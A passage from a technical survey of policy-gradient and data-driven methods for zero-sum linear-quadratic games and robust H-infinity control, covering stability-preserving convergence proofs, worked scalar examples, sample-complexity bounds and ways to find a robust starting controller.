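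Soleymani and Jaillet make this result quantitative. They choose one standard description for each nondegenerate controller and restrict attention to a bounded, closed and convex set of certificates. Within that set, the gap between a controller's norm and the best norm is at most a constant times the distance from zero to the norm's Clarke subdifferential at that controller. An almost stationary controller is therefore almost optimal, at least among those in the set.

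The bound isn't yet a guarantee for a complete algorithm, because the paper doesn't prove that any particular search method stays in such a set. The paper also gives a convergence rate for a version of Goldstein's method, but only by assuming that the subdifferential changes in a controlled way between nearby controllers. This assumption appears demanding near the scalar kink, where the slope is 0.26 at K = −5.99 and −0.56 at K = −6.005, so the allowance for change must be at least 0.8 over a distance of 0.015. The resulting bound on the gap can't be small there unless δ is smaller than the distance to the kink, although the true gap is only about 0.003.

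For a known model, Soleymani and Jaillet also describe a bisection on the convex problem that avoids these difficulties. Each step tests whether a given norm is achievable and halves the interval of candidates. The bisection ends with an explicit stabilizing controller within ε of the optimum, and the number of tests grows as log(1/ε).

Many practical controllers have a prescribed structure, for example when each actuator may use only its own sensor. Hu and colleagues say policy search matters most in structured and distributed control because no convex reformulation is available. In these cases, the convex-lifting proofs can't rule out bad stationary points.

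## Policy-gradient methods that converge and keep the system stable

A gradient method that converges to a stable pair in the LQ game has found the saddle point, but it may destabilize the system along the way. Three papers from 2019 and 2020 describe methods that provably avoid this. All three methods fully optimize one player before each small step of the other. They differ in which player takes the small steps and in what keeps those steps feasible.

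### Why a falling cost is not enough

For the ordinary regulator, a method keeps the system stable if every step lowers the cost and is short enough. Like the H-infinity norm, the cost is coercive, so all gains that cost no more than the current one lie at least some distance δ from the edge of the stabilizing set. A step shorter than δ can't reach the edge, and if it also lowers the cost, the same δ works for the next step. In the scalar regulator problem, for example, every gain that costs no more than K = −4 lies at least 0.22 from the edge. Zhang and colleagues point out in the mixed-design paper that this argument covers every descent method, because it uses only the shape of the cost.

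The game's cost is not coercive, because the worst-case cost x₀ᵀP_Kx₀ stays bounded at the edges of the robustly stabilizing interval. Moving from K = −6.6 to the edge near −4.95 would lower this cost from 54.1x₀² to 48.4x₀², but a slightly longer step would give the adversary an unlimited payoff. Gains with a lower cost than K = −6.6 can therefore lie arbitrarily close to infeasible ones.

The difference comes from the equation used to evaluate a gain. For the regulator, this is a linear Lyapunov equation, whose solution grows without bound as the system loses stability. Against a best-responding adversary, it is a quadratic Riccati equation, whose two real solutions merge at a finite value at the edge of the feasible set and disappear beyond it.

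Zhang and colleagues find problems with two obvious ways to keep the gains feasible. Shrinking the stepsize whenever the next gain would be infeasible might not converge in a finite number of iterations, because the cost function may not be smooth enough. Projecting each gain back onto the feasible set is hard because the set is defined by an upper limit on the H-infinity norm.

### Projecting the adversary

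Zhang and colleagues (2019) avoid the problem by reversing the order of play. The adversary takes the small steps, and the controller responds optimally to each one. With L fixed, the controller faces a regulator problem with dynamics A − CL and state cost Q − LᵀR_wL. If this state cost is positive definite, the problem is coercive again, and the methods of Fazel and colleagues solve it at a linear rate, meaning each step shrinks the error by at least a constant factor.

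To keep the state cost positive definite, the method projects L after every step onto the set where

Q − LᵀR_wL ≥ ζI

for some small ζ > 0. This set is convex and bounded, and the constraint applies directly to L, so the projection is practical. The outer step can use the plain gradient, the natural gradient or a Gauss-Newton direction, which also corrects for curvature. Zhang and colleagues prove that every pair along the way is stabilizing, whatever the outer stepsize. With suitable stepsizes, the squared length of the projected steps, averaged over N steps, shrinks like 1/N. Close to the saddle point the rate becomes linear.

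The proof assumes that the set contains the adversary's equilibrium gain, which requires Q − L\*ᵀR_wL\* to be positive definite. The scalar example violates this condition, since the set allows only gains with |L| below 0.694 and L\* = 0.8834. Zhang and colleagues note that their global result holds only in a weaker sense in such games, because a projected step can vanish when the projection cancels the gradient. In the scalar example, L climbs to about 0.694 and stops there, and the controller's best response is K = −5.44. This is close to the saddle-point gain of −5.50, but the theorem doesn't bound the difference in other games.

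Bu and colleagues also object that the projection doesn't ensure that at least one controller can stabilize the system against every L in the set. The proof in Zhang and colleagues' paper seems to answer this, because K\* stabilizes the system against every such L. Under K\*, no disturbance can raise the total cost above x₀ᵀPx₀, and for any L in the set, each step costs at least ζ times the squared size of the state. The sum of the squared sizes is therefore finite, so the state decays to zero. In the scalar example, the multiplier under K\* stays between 0.12 and 0.33 for all allowed L.

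A more practical weakness is that the method keeps the system stable for the current controller and adversary, but not necessarily for the same controller against a different adversary. For example, the method can start at L = −0.69, where the controller's best response is K = −4.91. That pair is stable, but this K lies just outside the robustly stabilizing interval, so a different adversary could raise the cost without limit.

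Zhang and colleagues introduced the projection mainly for the analysis. In many of their simulations, the method converged without it.

### Letting either player lead

Bu and colleagues removed the projection and the assumption about Q − L\*ᵀR_wL\*. They call the player that takes small steps the leader and the one that responds optimally the follower, after Stackelberg's economic model in which one firm moves first. The leader uses the natural gradient or the Gauss-Newton direction, which they call quasi-Newton. The follower may use either of these or the plain gradient.

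Without the assumption, the follower's problem is no longer coercive, so Bu and colleagues instead prove by contradiction that the follower's steps can't destabilize the system. Suppose the controller is the follower and L is fixed.

1. Assume that a step of permitted length takes the controller to the edge of stability. Along the step, the cost matrix stays between its starting value and the lowest achievable one, so it is still finite at the edge.
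2. At the edge, there is a direction v in which the state neither grows nor decays.
3. Compare the Lyapunov equations of the edge gain and the optimal gain. Because the cost matrices are finite, the equations can hold together only if both gains act identically on v.
4. The optimal gain would then fail to make v decay either. But the optimal gain is stabilizing, so the step can't have reached the edge.

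All this argument needs is a stabilizing best response. It doesn't matter whether the cost is high near the edge.

For a leader that uses the natural gradient, Bu and colleagues prove that the squared gradients have a finite sum over the run. This gives a sublinear rate, which is slower than shrinking by any constant factor per step, but the rate becomes linear near the saddle point. With quasi-Newton steps the rate is quadratic, so the remaining gap in cost is at most a constant times the square of the previous gap. In the scalar example with the adversary leading from L = 0, the gap starts at 1.76x₀². One quasi-Newton step moves L to 0.877 and reduces the gap to about 0.0001x₀².

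When the adversary leads, the method can start from L = 0 under mild conditions. The first controller is then the linear-quadratic regulator, which need not be robustly stabilizing. At γ = 1, for example, the regulator's norm is 1.24, which exceeds the limit of 1, and full alternation moves away from the saddle point even when it starts nearby. The adversary-led method doesn't have this problem. Its first quasi-Newton step moves L from 0 to 1.92, and the controller's response is K = −5.84, which has a norm of 0.96 and so meets the limit.

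An adversary-led run can also end at a controller that doesn't meet the limit. At γ = 0.9, where the game has no saddle point, the quasi-Newton method moves smoothly from L = 0 to 2.43 and then settles at the false stationary pair from the previous section, K = −6.03 and L = 2.48. The norm of that controller is 0.93, which exceeds γ. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a saddle point exists, but the user can't tell from the run that the assumption fails. With the controller leading, the user would find out at the start, since there is no robustly stabilizing gain to start from. Anyone who lets the adversary lead should compute the norm of the final controller.

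### An alleged error in the leader-follower proof

According to a NeurIPS reviewer of their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues said in their submission that an earlier paper with similar results contained a technical error, and they gave the details in a remark in the supplement. The reviewer identifies the earlier paper only by its reference number, but the description fits the paper by Bu and colleagues.

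In the main text of the published version, Zhang and colleagues don't repeat the allegation. They describe Bu and colleagues' paper as independent work that removes the projection with a different technique and under different assumptions. They also credit its "novel contradiction argument" with motivating their own proof that the adversary's updates stay stable. If the submission did mean this paper, the alleged error is probably in another part of it.

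The scalar example does show one mistake, which may or may not be the alleged error. For the version in which the controller leads, Bu and colleagues' lemma allows natural-gradient steps up to and including a maximum length, which is twice the limit Zhang and colleagues later used. From K = −6.501, where the worst-case cost is 48.4x₀², a step of exactly the maximum length lands on K = −4.946, the edge of the robustly stabilizing interval. The adversary has no stabilizing best response there, contrary to the lemma. Any shorter step from this start stays inside the interval, so replacing "at most" with "less than" corrects the lemma in this case. The convergence theorem for the adversary-led version uses half the maximum step and doesn't have this problem.

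### The double-loop natural gradient

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method lets the controller lead. It has an inner loop for the adversary and an outer loop for the controller.

1. Keep the controller K fixed and start the adversary at L = 0. Repeat L ← L + η_L∇_L C(K, L)Σ⁻¹ until L is close to the best response L(K).
2. Update the controller once, with K ← K − η∇_K C(K, L(K))Σ⁻¹.
3. Return to step 1.

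In RARL's schedule, this is alternating training with a very large N_L and N_K = 1. Full alternation differs only in that N_K is also large.

The theorem requires a robustly stabilizing starting controller and limits both stepsizes. Write W_K = R_u + BᵀP̃_KB, where P̃_K comes from the worst-case cost matrix P_K as before, and let ‖·‖ denote the largest singular value. The limits are

η_L ≤ 1 / (2‖R_w − CᵀP_{K,L}C‖) and η ≤ 1 / (2‖W_K‖)

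where P_{K,L} is the cost matrix of the current pair. The inner loop then keeps the system stable and converges to L(K) at a linear rate. In the scalar example with K = −6.6 and the largest allowed steps, L goes from 0 to −1.96, −2.51 and −2.56, so three updates bring it within 0.001 of the best response.

For the outer loop, the adversary's best response can be substituted into the controller's gradient. The update then takes the simple form

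K ← K − 2ηE_K, with E_K = W_KK − BᵀP̃_KA

and E_K is zero exactly when K satisfies the equation for the saddle-point gain.

### How each controller certifies the next

The main theorem about the outer loop states that if K is robustly stabilizing, so is the next controller. The method uses no projection and no penalty near the boundary of the feasible set. Zhang and colleagues call this implicit regularization in the mixed-design paper, because the iterates stay in the feasible set as if they were constrained to it. If the objective were coercive, every descent method would have this property, but here it depends on the direction of the step.

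The proof uses the old cost matrix P_K as evidence that the new controller K' is safe. By the bounded real lemma, it is enough to find one positive definite matrix P that satisfies the strict Riccati inequality for K' and leaves R_w − CᵀPC positive definite. P_K already meets the second requirement, because K is robustly stabilizing. For the first, define

F(K') = Q + K'ᵀR_uK' + (A − BK')ᵀP̃_K(A − BK') − P_K

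which has to be negative. At K' = K it is zero, since this is the Riccati equation for K. P̃_K doesn't depend on K', so F is an ordinary quadratic in K'. Expanding it around K gives

F(K') = (K' − K)ᵀE_K + E_Kᵀ(K' − K) + (K' − K)ᵀW_K(K' − K)

For the natural-gradient step, K' − K = −2ηE_K, and the expression becomes

−4ηE_KᵀE_K + 4η²E_KᵀW_KE_K

The first term is the improvement and the second is the curvature penalty. When η ≤ 1/(2‖W_K‖), the penalty cancels at most half the improvement, so F(K') ≤ −2ηE_KᵀE_K.

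This is almost enough, but the matrix E_KᵀE_K can be zero in some directions, and in those directions the inequality isn't strict. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small multiple α of another matrix to P_K. This matrix is the positive definite solution of a Lyapunov equation for the closed loop under the adversary's best response, and it exists because that closed loop is stable. Adding it changes the inequality by −αI plus terms that shrink faster than α, so for a small enough α the inequality is strict in every direction and K' is robustly stabilizing.

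The same calculation shows that the new worst-case cost matrix P_K' is no larger than P_K in the matrix sense, so the cost doesn't rise from any starting state. As P_K falls, so does W_K, which loosens the limit on the stepsize. A stepsize that is safe for the first controller is therefore safe for the whole run.

### One step from K = −6.6

The double loop succeeds from K = −6.6, where full alternation fails. With the earlier value P_K = 54.12,

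P̃_K = 54.12 × 2.0736 / 0.856 ≈ 131.1

W_K = 1 + 0.2025 × 131.1 ≈ 27.55

E_K = 27.55 × (−6.6) + 0.45 × 131.1 × 2.7 ≈ −22.53

The largest allowed stepsize is 1/(2 × 27.55) ≈ 0.018, more than three times the 0.005 used in the failed run. One step of this size gives

K' = −6.6 + 22.53/27.55 ≈ −5.78

which is well inside the robustly stabilizing interval. To check the certificate, put K' into the Riccati expression with the old P̃_K. The multiplier is now 0.098, and 1 + 5.78² + 0.098² × 131.1 ≈ 35.7, which is 18.4 less than P_K.

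The first step is in the same direction as in alternating training, but the adversary now responds before the controller moves again. Its best response to K = −5.78 is L = 0.40, which pushes the state away from zero. The new worst-case cost is 35.0x₀², compared with 33.97x₀² at the saddle point.

Recomputing the largest stepsize at each step gives −5.517 and −5.4958 as the next two controllers, and the second is within about 0.0001 of the saddle-point gain. If the stepsize stays at its initial value of 0.018, each later step removes a little over 40 percent of the remaining error, and ten steps bring the controller to within about 0.002 of that gain.

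### What the O(1/N) rate means

The proved rate is much more cautious than these figures. Zhang and colleagues show that the average of the squared size of E_K over the first N steps is at most

(trace of P at the start − trace of P in the limit) / (2ηN)

In the scalar run with constant stepsize, this bound is about 555/N. The squares sum to about 524 over the whole run, so the bound is nearly tight. However, the first step contributes 508 of that sum, and a bad start like this can keep the average large for a long time, even if the latest controller is almost perfect.

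Gradient domination, the property that made the regulator easy to solve, holds in the game near the saddle point, where it gives the natural gradient a faster, linear rate. Zhang and colleagues prove this in the mixed-design paper under the extra condition that the disturbance can push the state in every direction. Their simulations also converge slowly at first and at a linear rate later.

One NeurIPS reviewer was dissatisfied with the global convergence rate and asked for running times. The reviewer also pointed out that the known way to accelerate the method, the Gauss-Newton step, can't be used without a model, and considered this a major weakness in a paper aimed at the reinforcement learning community.

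Wu, Barakat and colleagues (2025) later strengthened the result for nested methods in *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence*. They proved that the last iterate converges globally at a linear rate in the finite-horizon game with exact gradients. This is more useful to a designer than a guarantee for the average iterate, because the designer deploys the last controller.

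### Why the plain gradient lacks the guarantee

The plain gradient multiplies E_K by a correlation matrix, so the step is K' − K = −2ηE_KΣ. With this step, the part of F(K') that should be negative becomes

−2η(ΣE_KᵀE_K + E_KᵀE_KΣ)

The matrix in parentheses need not be positive semidefinite, although both of its factors are. For example, if E_KᵀE_K has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the sum has an eigenvalue of about −0.12. The average cost still falls, because it depends on a weighted trace, but the worst-case cost from some starting states can rise. P_K then no longer certifies the new controller. With a single state variable, this problem doesn't arise, because Σ is a positive number and the plain gradient is a natural gradient with a different stepsize.

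In the mixed-design paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the plain gradient with the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton methods on a system with three state variables. They drew a random stabilizing controller and set the limit on the norm to 1.00001 times that controller's own norm, so each run started just below the limit. The natural gradient and two Gauss-Newton runs converged and stayed below the limit. The paper gives inconsistent results for the plain gradient. It first states that all methods converged and respected the limit, then that the plain gradient violated the limit and failed to converge even with a stepsize of 10⁻⁷. The second statement is plausible, since from a start this close to the limit, even a small step in a slightly wrong direction can cross it. The plain gradient converged in several other examples, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether some constant stepsize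 always works.

The plain gradient can also stop before reaching the optimal gain. In another test, the second of two state variables receives neither control nor disturbance, so its gain c has no effect on the average cost under noise. Every value of c gives a stationary point, and the plain gradient stops at whichever one it reaches. The natural gradient and Gauss-Newton methods found the optimal gain, with c = 0, in all 50 trials. They don't multiply by the singular correlation matrix, so they still account for the control effort c would cause if the second state were nonzero.

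The Gauss-Newton update corrects for curvature by multiplying the natural gradient by W_K⁻¹:

K ← K − 2ηW_K⁻¹E_K

The Gauss-Newton update is safe for every η up to 1/2, a limit that doesn't depend on the system. At η = 1/2 it moves straight to the minimum of F. This is policy iteration, the classical method that evaluates a policy and then chooses the best action at each state given that evaluation. Zhang and colleagues prove that Gauss-Newton has the same O(1/N) global rate and converges quadratically near the optimum. With one state variable and one control input, the η = 1/2 step is the same as the largest natural-gradient step, which explains the rapid convergence from −6.6.

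Keeping the norm below its limit at every step is an advantage over some existing software. Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with HIFOO, a package for robust control design, on a continuous-time system over 100 trials. When the limit was 3, HIFOO's search reached a norm of 3.44, whereas the policy-gradient methods never exceeded the limit and ran almost six times as fast. When the limit was 1, they took 4.7 seconds, compared with 1.8 for HIFOO. They spent more than 90 percent of that time searching at random for a controller that satisfied the limit, because they can't start without one.

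### Training the adversary less

Solving the adversary's problem before every controller step takes a lot of computation, and RARL doesn't do it. Zhang and colleagues' single-step schedules mostly worked from robustly stabilizing starting points, but some runs with a finite N_L above 1 failed. Simultaneous natural-gradient updates also worked well from such starting points, even with the same stepsize for both players, which the 2020 paper calls surprising.

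The double-loop proof doesn't cover these schedules because its certificate requires L to be the adversary's best response to K. For any other L, the cost matrix of the current pair understates the worst-case cost, so it can't be used to certify the next controller. For example, at K = −4.6 and L = 0, the cost is 36.7x₀², but the adversary could make it infinite.

The scalar example suggests why simultaneous updates often work anyway. From K = −6.6 and L = 0 with a stepsize of 0.005, the controller moves towards the saddle point about six times as fast as the adversary moves away from it. The adversary's gain falls only to about −0.06 before rising again, whereas in full alternation it reaches −2.56. The controller therefore never responds to the extreme adversary gain that sends it in the wrong direction under full alternation.

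Simultaneous updates also work from K = −4.6, where the adversary alone would destabilize the system. At the first step, the controller's gain falls by 0.058 and the adversary's rises by 0.035. The multiplier falls because a unit of K affects it three times as much as a unit of L. After nine steps K has entered the robustly stabilizing interval, and both gains then converge. If the adversary had a larger stepsize or more effect on the state, it could bring the system to the edge of stability before K entered that interval.

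These calculations use exact gradients and cover two starting points in one system. The earlier linear analysis guarantees convergence for small steps near the saddle point, but it does not cover distant starting points. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues listed the global convergence of descent-ascent methods as a question for future work and wrote that it was unclear which starting conditions such methods need.

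The table compares the guarantees in the three papers and the mixed-design paper. All of them assume that the game has a suitable stabilizing solution.

| Method | Player taking small steps | Further assumptions | Proved rate | What stays stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected nested gradient (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) | Adversary | Q − L\*ᵀR_wL\* positive definite; L starts in the projection set | O(1/N), linear near the saddle point | Every pair |
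| Leader-follower, natural gradient (Bu and colleagues, 2019) | Either | The follower has a stabilizing best response to the leader's first gain | Sublinear, linear near the saddle point | Every pair |
| Leader-follower, quasi-Newton (Bu and colleagues, 2019) | Either | The same | Quadratic | Every pair |
| Double-loop natural gradient (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) | Controller | Robustly stabilizing start | O(1/N) outer, linear inner | Every pair, and every controller is robustly stabilizing |
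| Gauss-Newton for mixed design (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) | Controller | Robustly stabilizing start | O(1/N), quadratic near the optimum at η = 1/2 | Every controller is robustly stabilizing |
| Single-step or simultaneous updates (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) | Both | Robustly stabilizing start in most successful tests | None in the paper | No guarantee in the paper |

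## Learning from data and finding a safe starting controller

The guarantees so far assume exact gradients, which require the matrices A, B and C. A learner without these matrices has to estimate the gradients from runs of the system. Training can still converge if the estimation errors are small enough. However, most methods have to start from a robustly stabilizing controller, which must be found before training begins.

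### Estimating a gradient from costs

Zeroth-order methods use only the total cost of each run. The learner adds a small random perturbation to the gain, runs the system and records the cost. The one-point estimate of the gradient from this run is

(d/r) × cost × U

where U is the random direction of the perturbation, r is its size and d is the number of entries in the gain. Costlier directions get more weight, so the average over many runs points approximately uphill.

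In the scalar example with x₀ = 1, the worst-case cost has a slope of 12.7 at K = −5.2. With r = 0.1, the learner tries either K = −5.1, where the cost is 37.28 and the slope estimate is 373, or K = −5.3, where the cost is 34.58 and the estimate is −346. The average of the two estimates is 13.5, close to the true slope, but each one is so far off that the learner needs about 70,000 runs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the slope.

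The two-point estimate is the difference between the two costs divided by 2r, which gives 13.5 from a single pair of runs. A smaller r would reduce the remaining bias but make one-point estimates noisier. A larger r can push the perturbed gain outside the robustly stabilizing interval. At K = −5, for example, a perturbation of 0.1 can give K = −4.9, where the adversary can raise the cost without limit.

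### Why one bad estimate can end the training

The game's worst-case cost stays bounded up to the edge of the robust set, so the learner may get no warning before a bad step takes the controller outside the set.

At K = −6.6, the lower edge of the interval is 0.06 away and the upper edge is 1.65 away. The largest allowed natural-gradient step raises K by 0.82, so the controller leaves the interval at the top if the estimated gradient is slightly more than twice the true one. If the estimate has the wrong sign, less than a tenth of the true size is enough to push the controller out at the bottom. A one-point estimate from a single run with r = 0.05 has the wrong sign half the time and would move K by more than 10.

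In their 2021 paper on derivative-free training, Zhang and colleagues solve this problem for games with a fixed number of steps. They start from a robust controller K₀ and define a smaller safe set around it, containing the controllers whose worst-case cost matrix exceeds that of K₀ by no more than a fixed margin. They choose the margin so that the smallest eigenvalue of R_w − CᵀPC never falls below half its starting value.

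An exact natural-gradient step does not raise the cost matrix, but an estimated step may raise it slightly, and these increases add up over the run. With enough samples per step, the total increase stays within the margin with high probability, so every controller in the run keeps the attenuation level γ.

This argument depends on the fixed number of steps. When that number is fixed, the adversary's problem has a solution as long as R_w − CᵀPC is positive definite at every step, so a limit on P is enough to keep the controller safe. In the infinite-horizon scalar game, R_w − C²P_K is still positive at the edges of the robust interval (0.98 at one and 0.62 at the other), so a limit on P doesn't always keep the controller away from them. Zhang and colleagues left open whether derivative-free training preserves robustness in the infinite-horizon case.

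### The first sample bounds

The 2021 algorithm is a data-driven version of the double loop. In the inner loop, the learner perturbs the adversary's gain, estimates the natural gradient and improves the adversary until it is nearly a best response. In the outer loop, the learner perturbs the controller's gain many times, runs the whole inner loop again for each perturbed gain, and then updates the controller once. It gets the state correlation matrix from separate runs with unperturbed gains, which avoids a bias but doubles the number of runs.

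The learner must be able to choose the disturbances and observe the resulting costs and states, but it does not need to know the system matrices. The theorem also assumes that the random noise is bounded and reaches every direction of the state, and that the game has a saddle point.

The inner loop needs on the order of ε⁻² samples to bring the adversary's payoff within ε of its maximum. The outer loop needs about ε⁻⁵ samples, not counting those the inner loops use, to bring the average squared natural gradient down to ε.

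Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a system with three state variables over five steps. When they learned the adversary from data, they used a million samples for each of its updates and updated the controller exactly. When they learned the controller from data, they used 500,000 samples per update and computed the adversary from the model. Both versions converged, and in the second the controller stayed in the robust set. They didn't report a run where both players learned from data.

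In their experiments with exact gradients, they took smaller steps when starting near the edge. The smallest eigenvalue of R_w − CᵀPC was 0.50 for one starting controller and 0.02 for another, and they used an outer stepsize about twelve times smaller for the second. They also report that simultaneous and alternating updates diverged with stepsizes as small as 10⁻¹¹. However, they didn't require the starting controller to be robust in those runs, so we can't tell from them what these updates do from a safe start.

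### Reducing the number of samples

Wu (2023), in a master's thesis on the same game, calculated that the 2021 algorithm needs about ε⁻⁹ samples, counting the inner loops, so halving ε would multiply the number of samples by 512.

The thesis reduces this number mainly by running the inner loop once per controller update instead of once per perturbation. The learner finds a nearly optimal adversary for the current controller and keeps it fixed while perturbing the controller. This works because the adversary's gain is already optimal, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on the cost. In the scalar example at K = −5.2, the true slope is 12.7. The two-point estimate is 13.5 when the adversary responds to each perturbation and happens to be closer, at 12.9, when the adversary is fixed.

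A more careful error analysis also allows larger perturbations and a less accurate inner loop. Wu obtained a total sample count of about ε⁻³ with one-point estimates and ε⁻² with two-point estimates. The two-point version requires both runs to have exactly the same noise, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real machine.

*Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Wu, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) removed this limitation by proving the ε⁻² bound for one-point estimates. Halving ε now multiplies the number of samples by only about four. The result still covers only games with a fixed number of steps. It also still requires a robust starting controller, since the analysis relies on the same implicit regularization, which can't make a fragile controller robust.

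With exact gradients, one can avoid this requirement by letting the adversary take the small steps, as Bu and colleagues did. But Wu points out that their analysis needs the exact solution of the inner problem and doesn't extend easily to learning from data.

### Q-learning and policy iteration

Unlike zeroth-order methods, Q-learning and data-driven policy iteration use the fact that the system is linear. If the value of the next state is x'ᵀPx', then the cost of a step plus this value is a quadratic function of x, u and w, with only six coefficients in the scalar example. The learner can fit these coefficients by regression from recorded states, inputs and disturbances, then use them to calculate improved gains.

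One version of Q-learning follows value iteration, which starts from the guess P = 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the game's Riccati equation. In the scalar example, P takes the values 1, 7.1, 22.9 and 32.0 as it converges to 33.97. The corresponding controller gains are −1.02, −3.66, −5.17 and −5.45. This method needs no starting controller, but the first two gains don't stabilize the system, so the learner shouldn't use them to collect long runs of data. Wu notes that Al-Tamimi and colleagues presented a Q-learning method for the game in 2007 without analyzing how many samples it needs.

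Policy iteration starts from a controller and improves it. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study a version with two loops for the infinite-horizon problem. The inner loop finds the adversary's best response, and the outer loop then updates the controller with a full Gauss-Newton step. They prove that, with exact updates, the worst-case cost approaches its optimum at a linear rate. They also prove that the number of inner iterations needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow as the outer loop proceeds.

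The main result is that the method still reaches a neighborhood of the optimal controller if the error in every update is below a certain threshold. Smaller errors lead to a smaller neighborhood. The threshold depends on the starting controller, which must be robustly stabilizing.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that the set of robust controllers whose worst-case cost is below a given limit is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. In the scalar example, this is false when the limit is the cost at K = −6.6. The set then contains gains arbitrarily close to −4.95, where the cost is only 48.4x₀², but not −4.95 itself. The conclusion still holds in this example. An exact update from anywhere in the robust interval lands between −5.87 and −5.50, so an error of up to 0.5 can't move the controller outside the interval. If every update is off by 0.1, the worst-case cost ends within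 about 0.15x₀² of its optimum.

The data-driven version is off-policy, so the learner collects data with one pair of gains, the exploratory gains, and uses the data to improve another pair. The learner adds random noise to both inputs so that the data cover all directions. Only the exploratory gains run on the system, so an error in the learned controller can't destabilize the system during data collection. The exploratory gains must keep the state from diverging, because the method assumes the state settles into a stationary distribution.

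This method used far less data than the zeroth-order one. On a system with the same A, B and C as in the 2021 experiments, Cui and colleagues came close to the optimal controller with 5,000 time steps of data in total. For a pole balanced on a cart, they used 10,000 steps, or 100 seconds of operation. The two papers use different costs and horizons, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a gap this large is plausible because policy iteration gets an equation for the unknown coefficients from each recorded step.

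### Counting the cost of learning

Sample bounds give the amount of data needed for a good final controller, but they don't measure how badly the system performs during learning, which matters when learning on a real machine. Regret measures this as the extra cost accumulated during learning compared with playing the equilibrium from the start. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* develops what it calls a certified algorithm for unknown dynamics and analyses its regret.

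In this game, low regret measured by the game's own cost doesn't imply stability. For example, at K = −4.6 and L ≈ 3.27, the total cost is zero although the state diverges. A guarantee of safe online learning therefore needs a separate bound on the state.

### Making a stabilizing controller robust

Suppose that the available controller is stabilizing but not robustly stabilizing, like K = −4.6. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues propose to repair it before adversarial training begins. They lower its weighted H-infinity norm step by step,

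K ← K − αg

where g is an estimate of the norm's slope, and stop when the norm falls below 1, which makes the controller robustly stabilizing. To estimate the slope, they change one entry of K at a time by a small amount in each direction and compare the two norms.

They demonstrate this starting from K = −4.6, where the adversary alone would destabilize the system. The weighted norm there is 1.33 and its slope is 1.34. With their stepsize of α = 0.007, the first step moves K down by about 0.009. After about 55 steps, K passes −4.95 and the norm falls below 1. Single-step adversarial training with a stepsize of 0.005 then converges to the saddle point.

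Stopping as soon as the norm falls below 1 leaves the controller close to that limit. This is good enough with exact gradients, but a learner with noisy estimates needs a larger margin. About 70 more steps would take K to −5.2 and the norm to 0.86.

The method assumes an oracle that returns the norm of any stable system. If the model is known, standard software calculates this norm by bisection. Otherwise, the learner can apply disturbances of different frequencies and measure how strongly the system amplifies them. In the scalar example at K = −4.6, the worst disturbance is constant, so the learner could apply a constant force and measure how far the state moves.

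The accuracy of these measurements limits how small the changes in K can be. Zhang and colleagues change K by 10⁻⁸ in the scalar run, which alters the norm by about 10⁻⁸ and so requires an almost perfect oracle. If each measured norm may be off by 0.01, a change of 0.05 in each direction is more sensible, because the two norms then differ by about 0.13 and the measurement errors distort the slope by at most about 15 percent. For noisy oracles, the 2020 paper uses random perturbations, as in the zeroth-order methods above.

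Zhang and colleagues left theoretical guarantees for this repair to future work. Guo and Hu later proved that direct norm minimization converges, which provides much of the missing theory if the learner can compute the norm's subgradients accurately.

### Starting from the regulator

A simpler option is to train the controller without an adversary first. Ordinary policy gradient converges to the regulator's gain from any stabilizing start, and it needs no norm oracle. In the scalar example, it moves K from −4.6 to −5.20, which is robustly stabilizing at γ = 1.44, so adversarial training can start from there.

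This works only if the regulator's H-infinity norm is below γ. The norm is 1.24 in the example, so the method fails for γ = 1.2 or γ = 1. When the norm is below γ, adversarial training can still lower the worst-case cost, but a designer who needs a stronger guarantee than the regulator's has to find another starting controller.

Lowering γ in stages lets the designer use the regulator as a starting point for reaching smaller values of γ. The saddle-point controller for a given γ always has a norm strictly below γ, so after solving one game, the designer can lower γ to slightly above that controller's norm and start the next game from the same controller. The table shows four stages in the scalar example, beginning with the regulator.

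| γ | Norm of the starting controller | Saddle-point gain | Norm of the saddle-point controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.239 | −5.60 | 1.041 |
| 1.05 | 1.041 | −5.78 | 0.976 |
| 0.98 | 0.976 | −5.88 | 0.946 |
| 0.95 | 0.946 | −5.93 | 0.932 |

Two stages are enough to produce a starting controller for γ = 1, where the regulator itself fails. Progress slows as γ approaches 0.912, the lowest level any controller can achieve. Each stage should use the double loop, because full alternation moves away from the saddle point when γ is below about 1.21.

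The norm directly gives the designer the limit on how far γ can fall at each stage. In a simulator, one can instead keep the controller fixed, lower γ and train the adversary alone. If the adversary settles at a gain that leaves the system stable, the controller is robust at the new level. If the system becomes unstable, γ was too low. This test is unsuitable for a real machine because failing it destabilizes the machine. With off-policy policy iteration, the same recorded data can be used for every γ, because γ changes the penalty but not the dynamics.

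### Why not design the controller directly?

One objection to adversarial training is that someone who can find a robust starting controller may be able to design the final one without it. This is largely correct for linear systems, since solving the game's Riccati equation gives the saddle-point controller directly when the model is known.

A designer who has no model can estimate one from data. In the scalar example without noise, three steps with varied inputs determine A, B and C exactly, whereas a one-point method needs tens of thousands of runs for one reasonable gradient estimate. The designer can collect these three steps without a stabilizing controller, because the state grows little in so short a time. Most of the learning methods above need one from the start.

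Cui and colleagues find their starting controller by estimating the system matrices from the exploratory data by regression, then solving a set of linear matrix inequalities, derived from the bounded real lemma, for a robust gain. They prove that this succeeds with enough data. They could then put the estimated model into the Riccati equation instead of continuing with policy iteration.

Wu defends policy search by arguing that model-based methods don't adapt easily when the learner has only a simulator. This defense is weak when the simulator is linear, because regression on its output recovers the matrices. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues themselves list model-based approaches with better sample bounds as future work.

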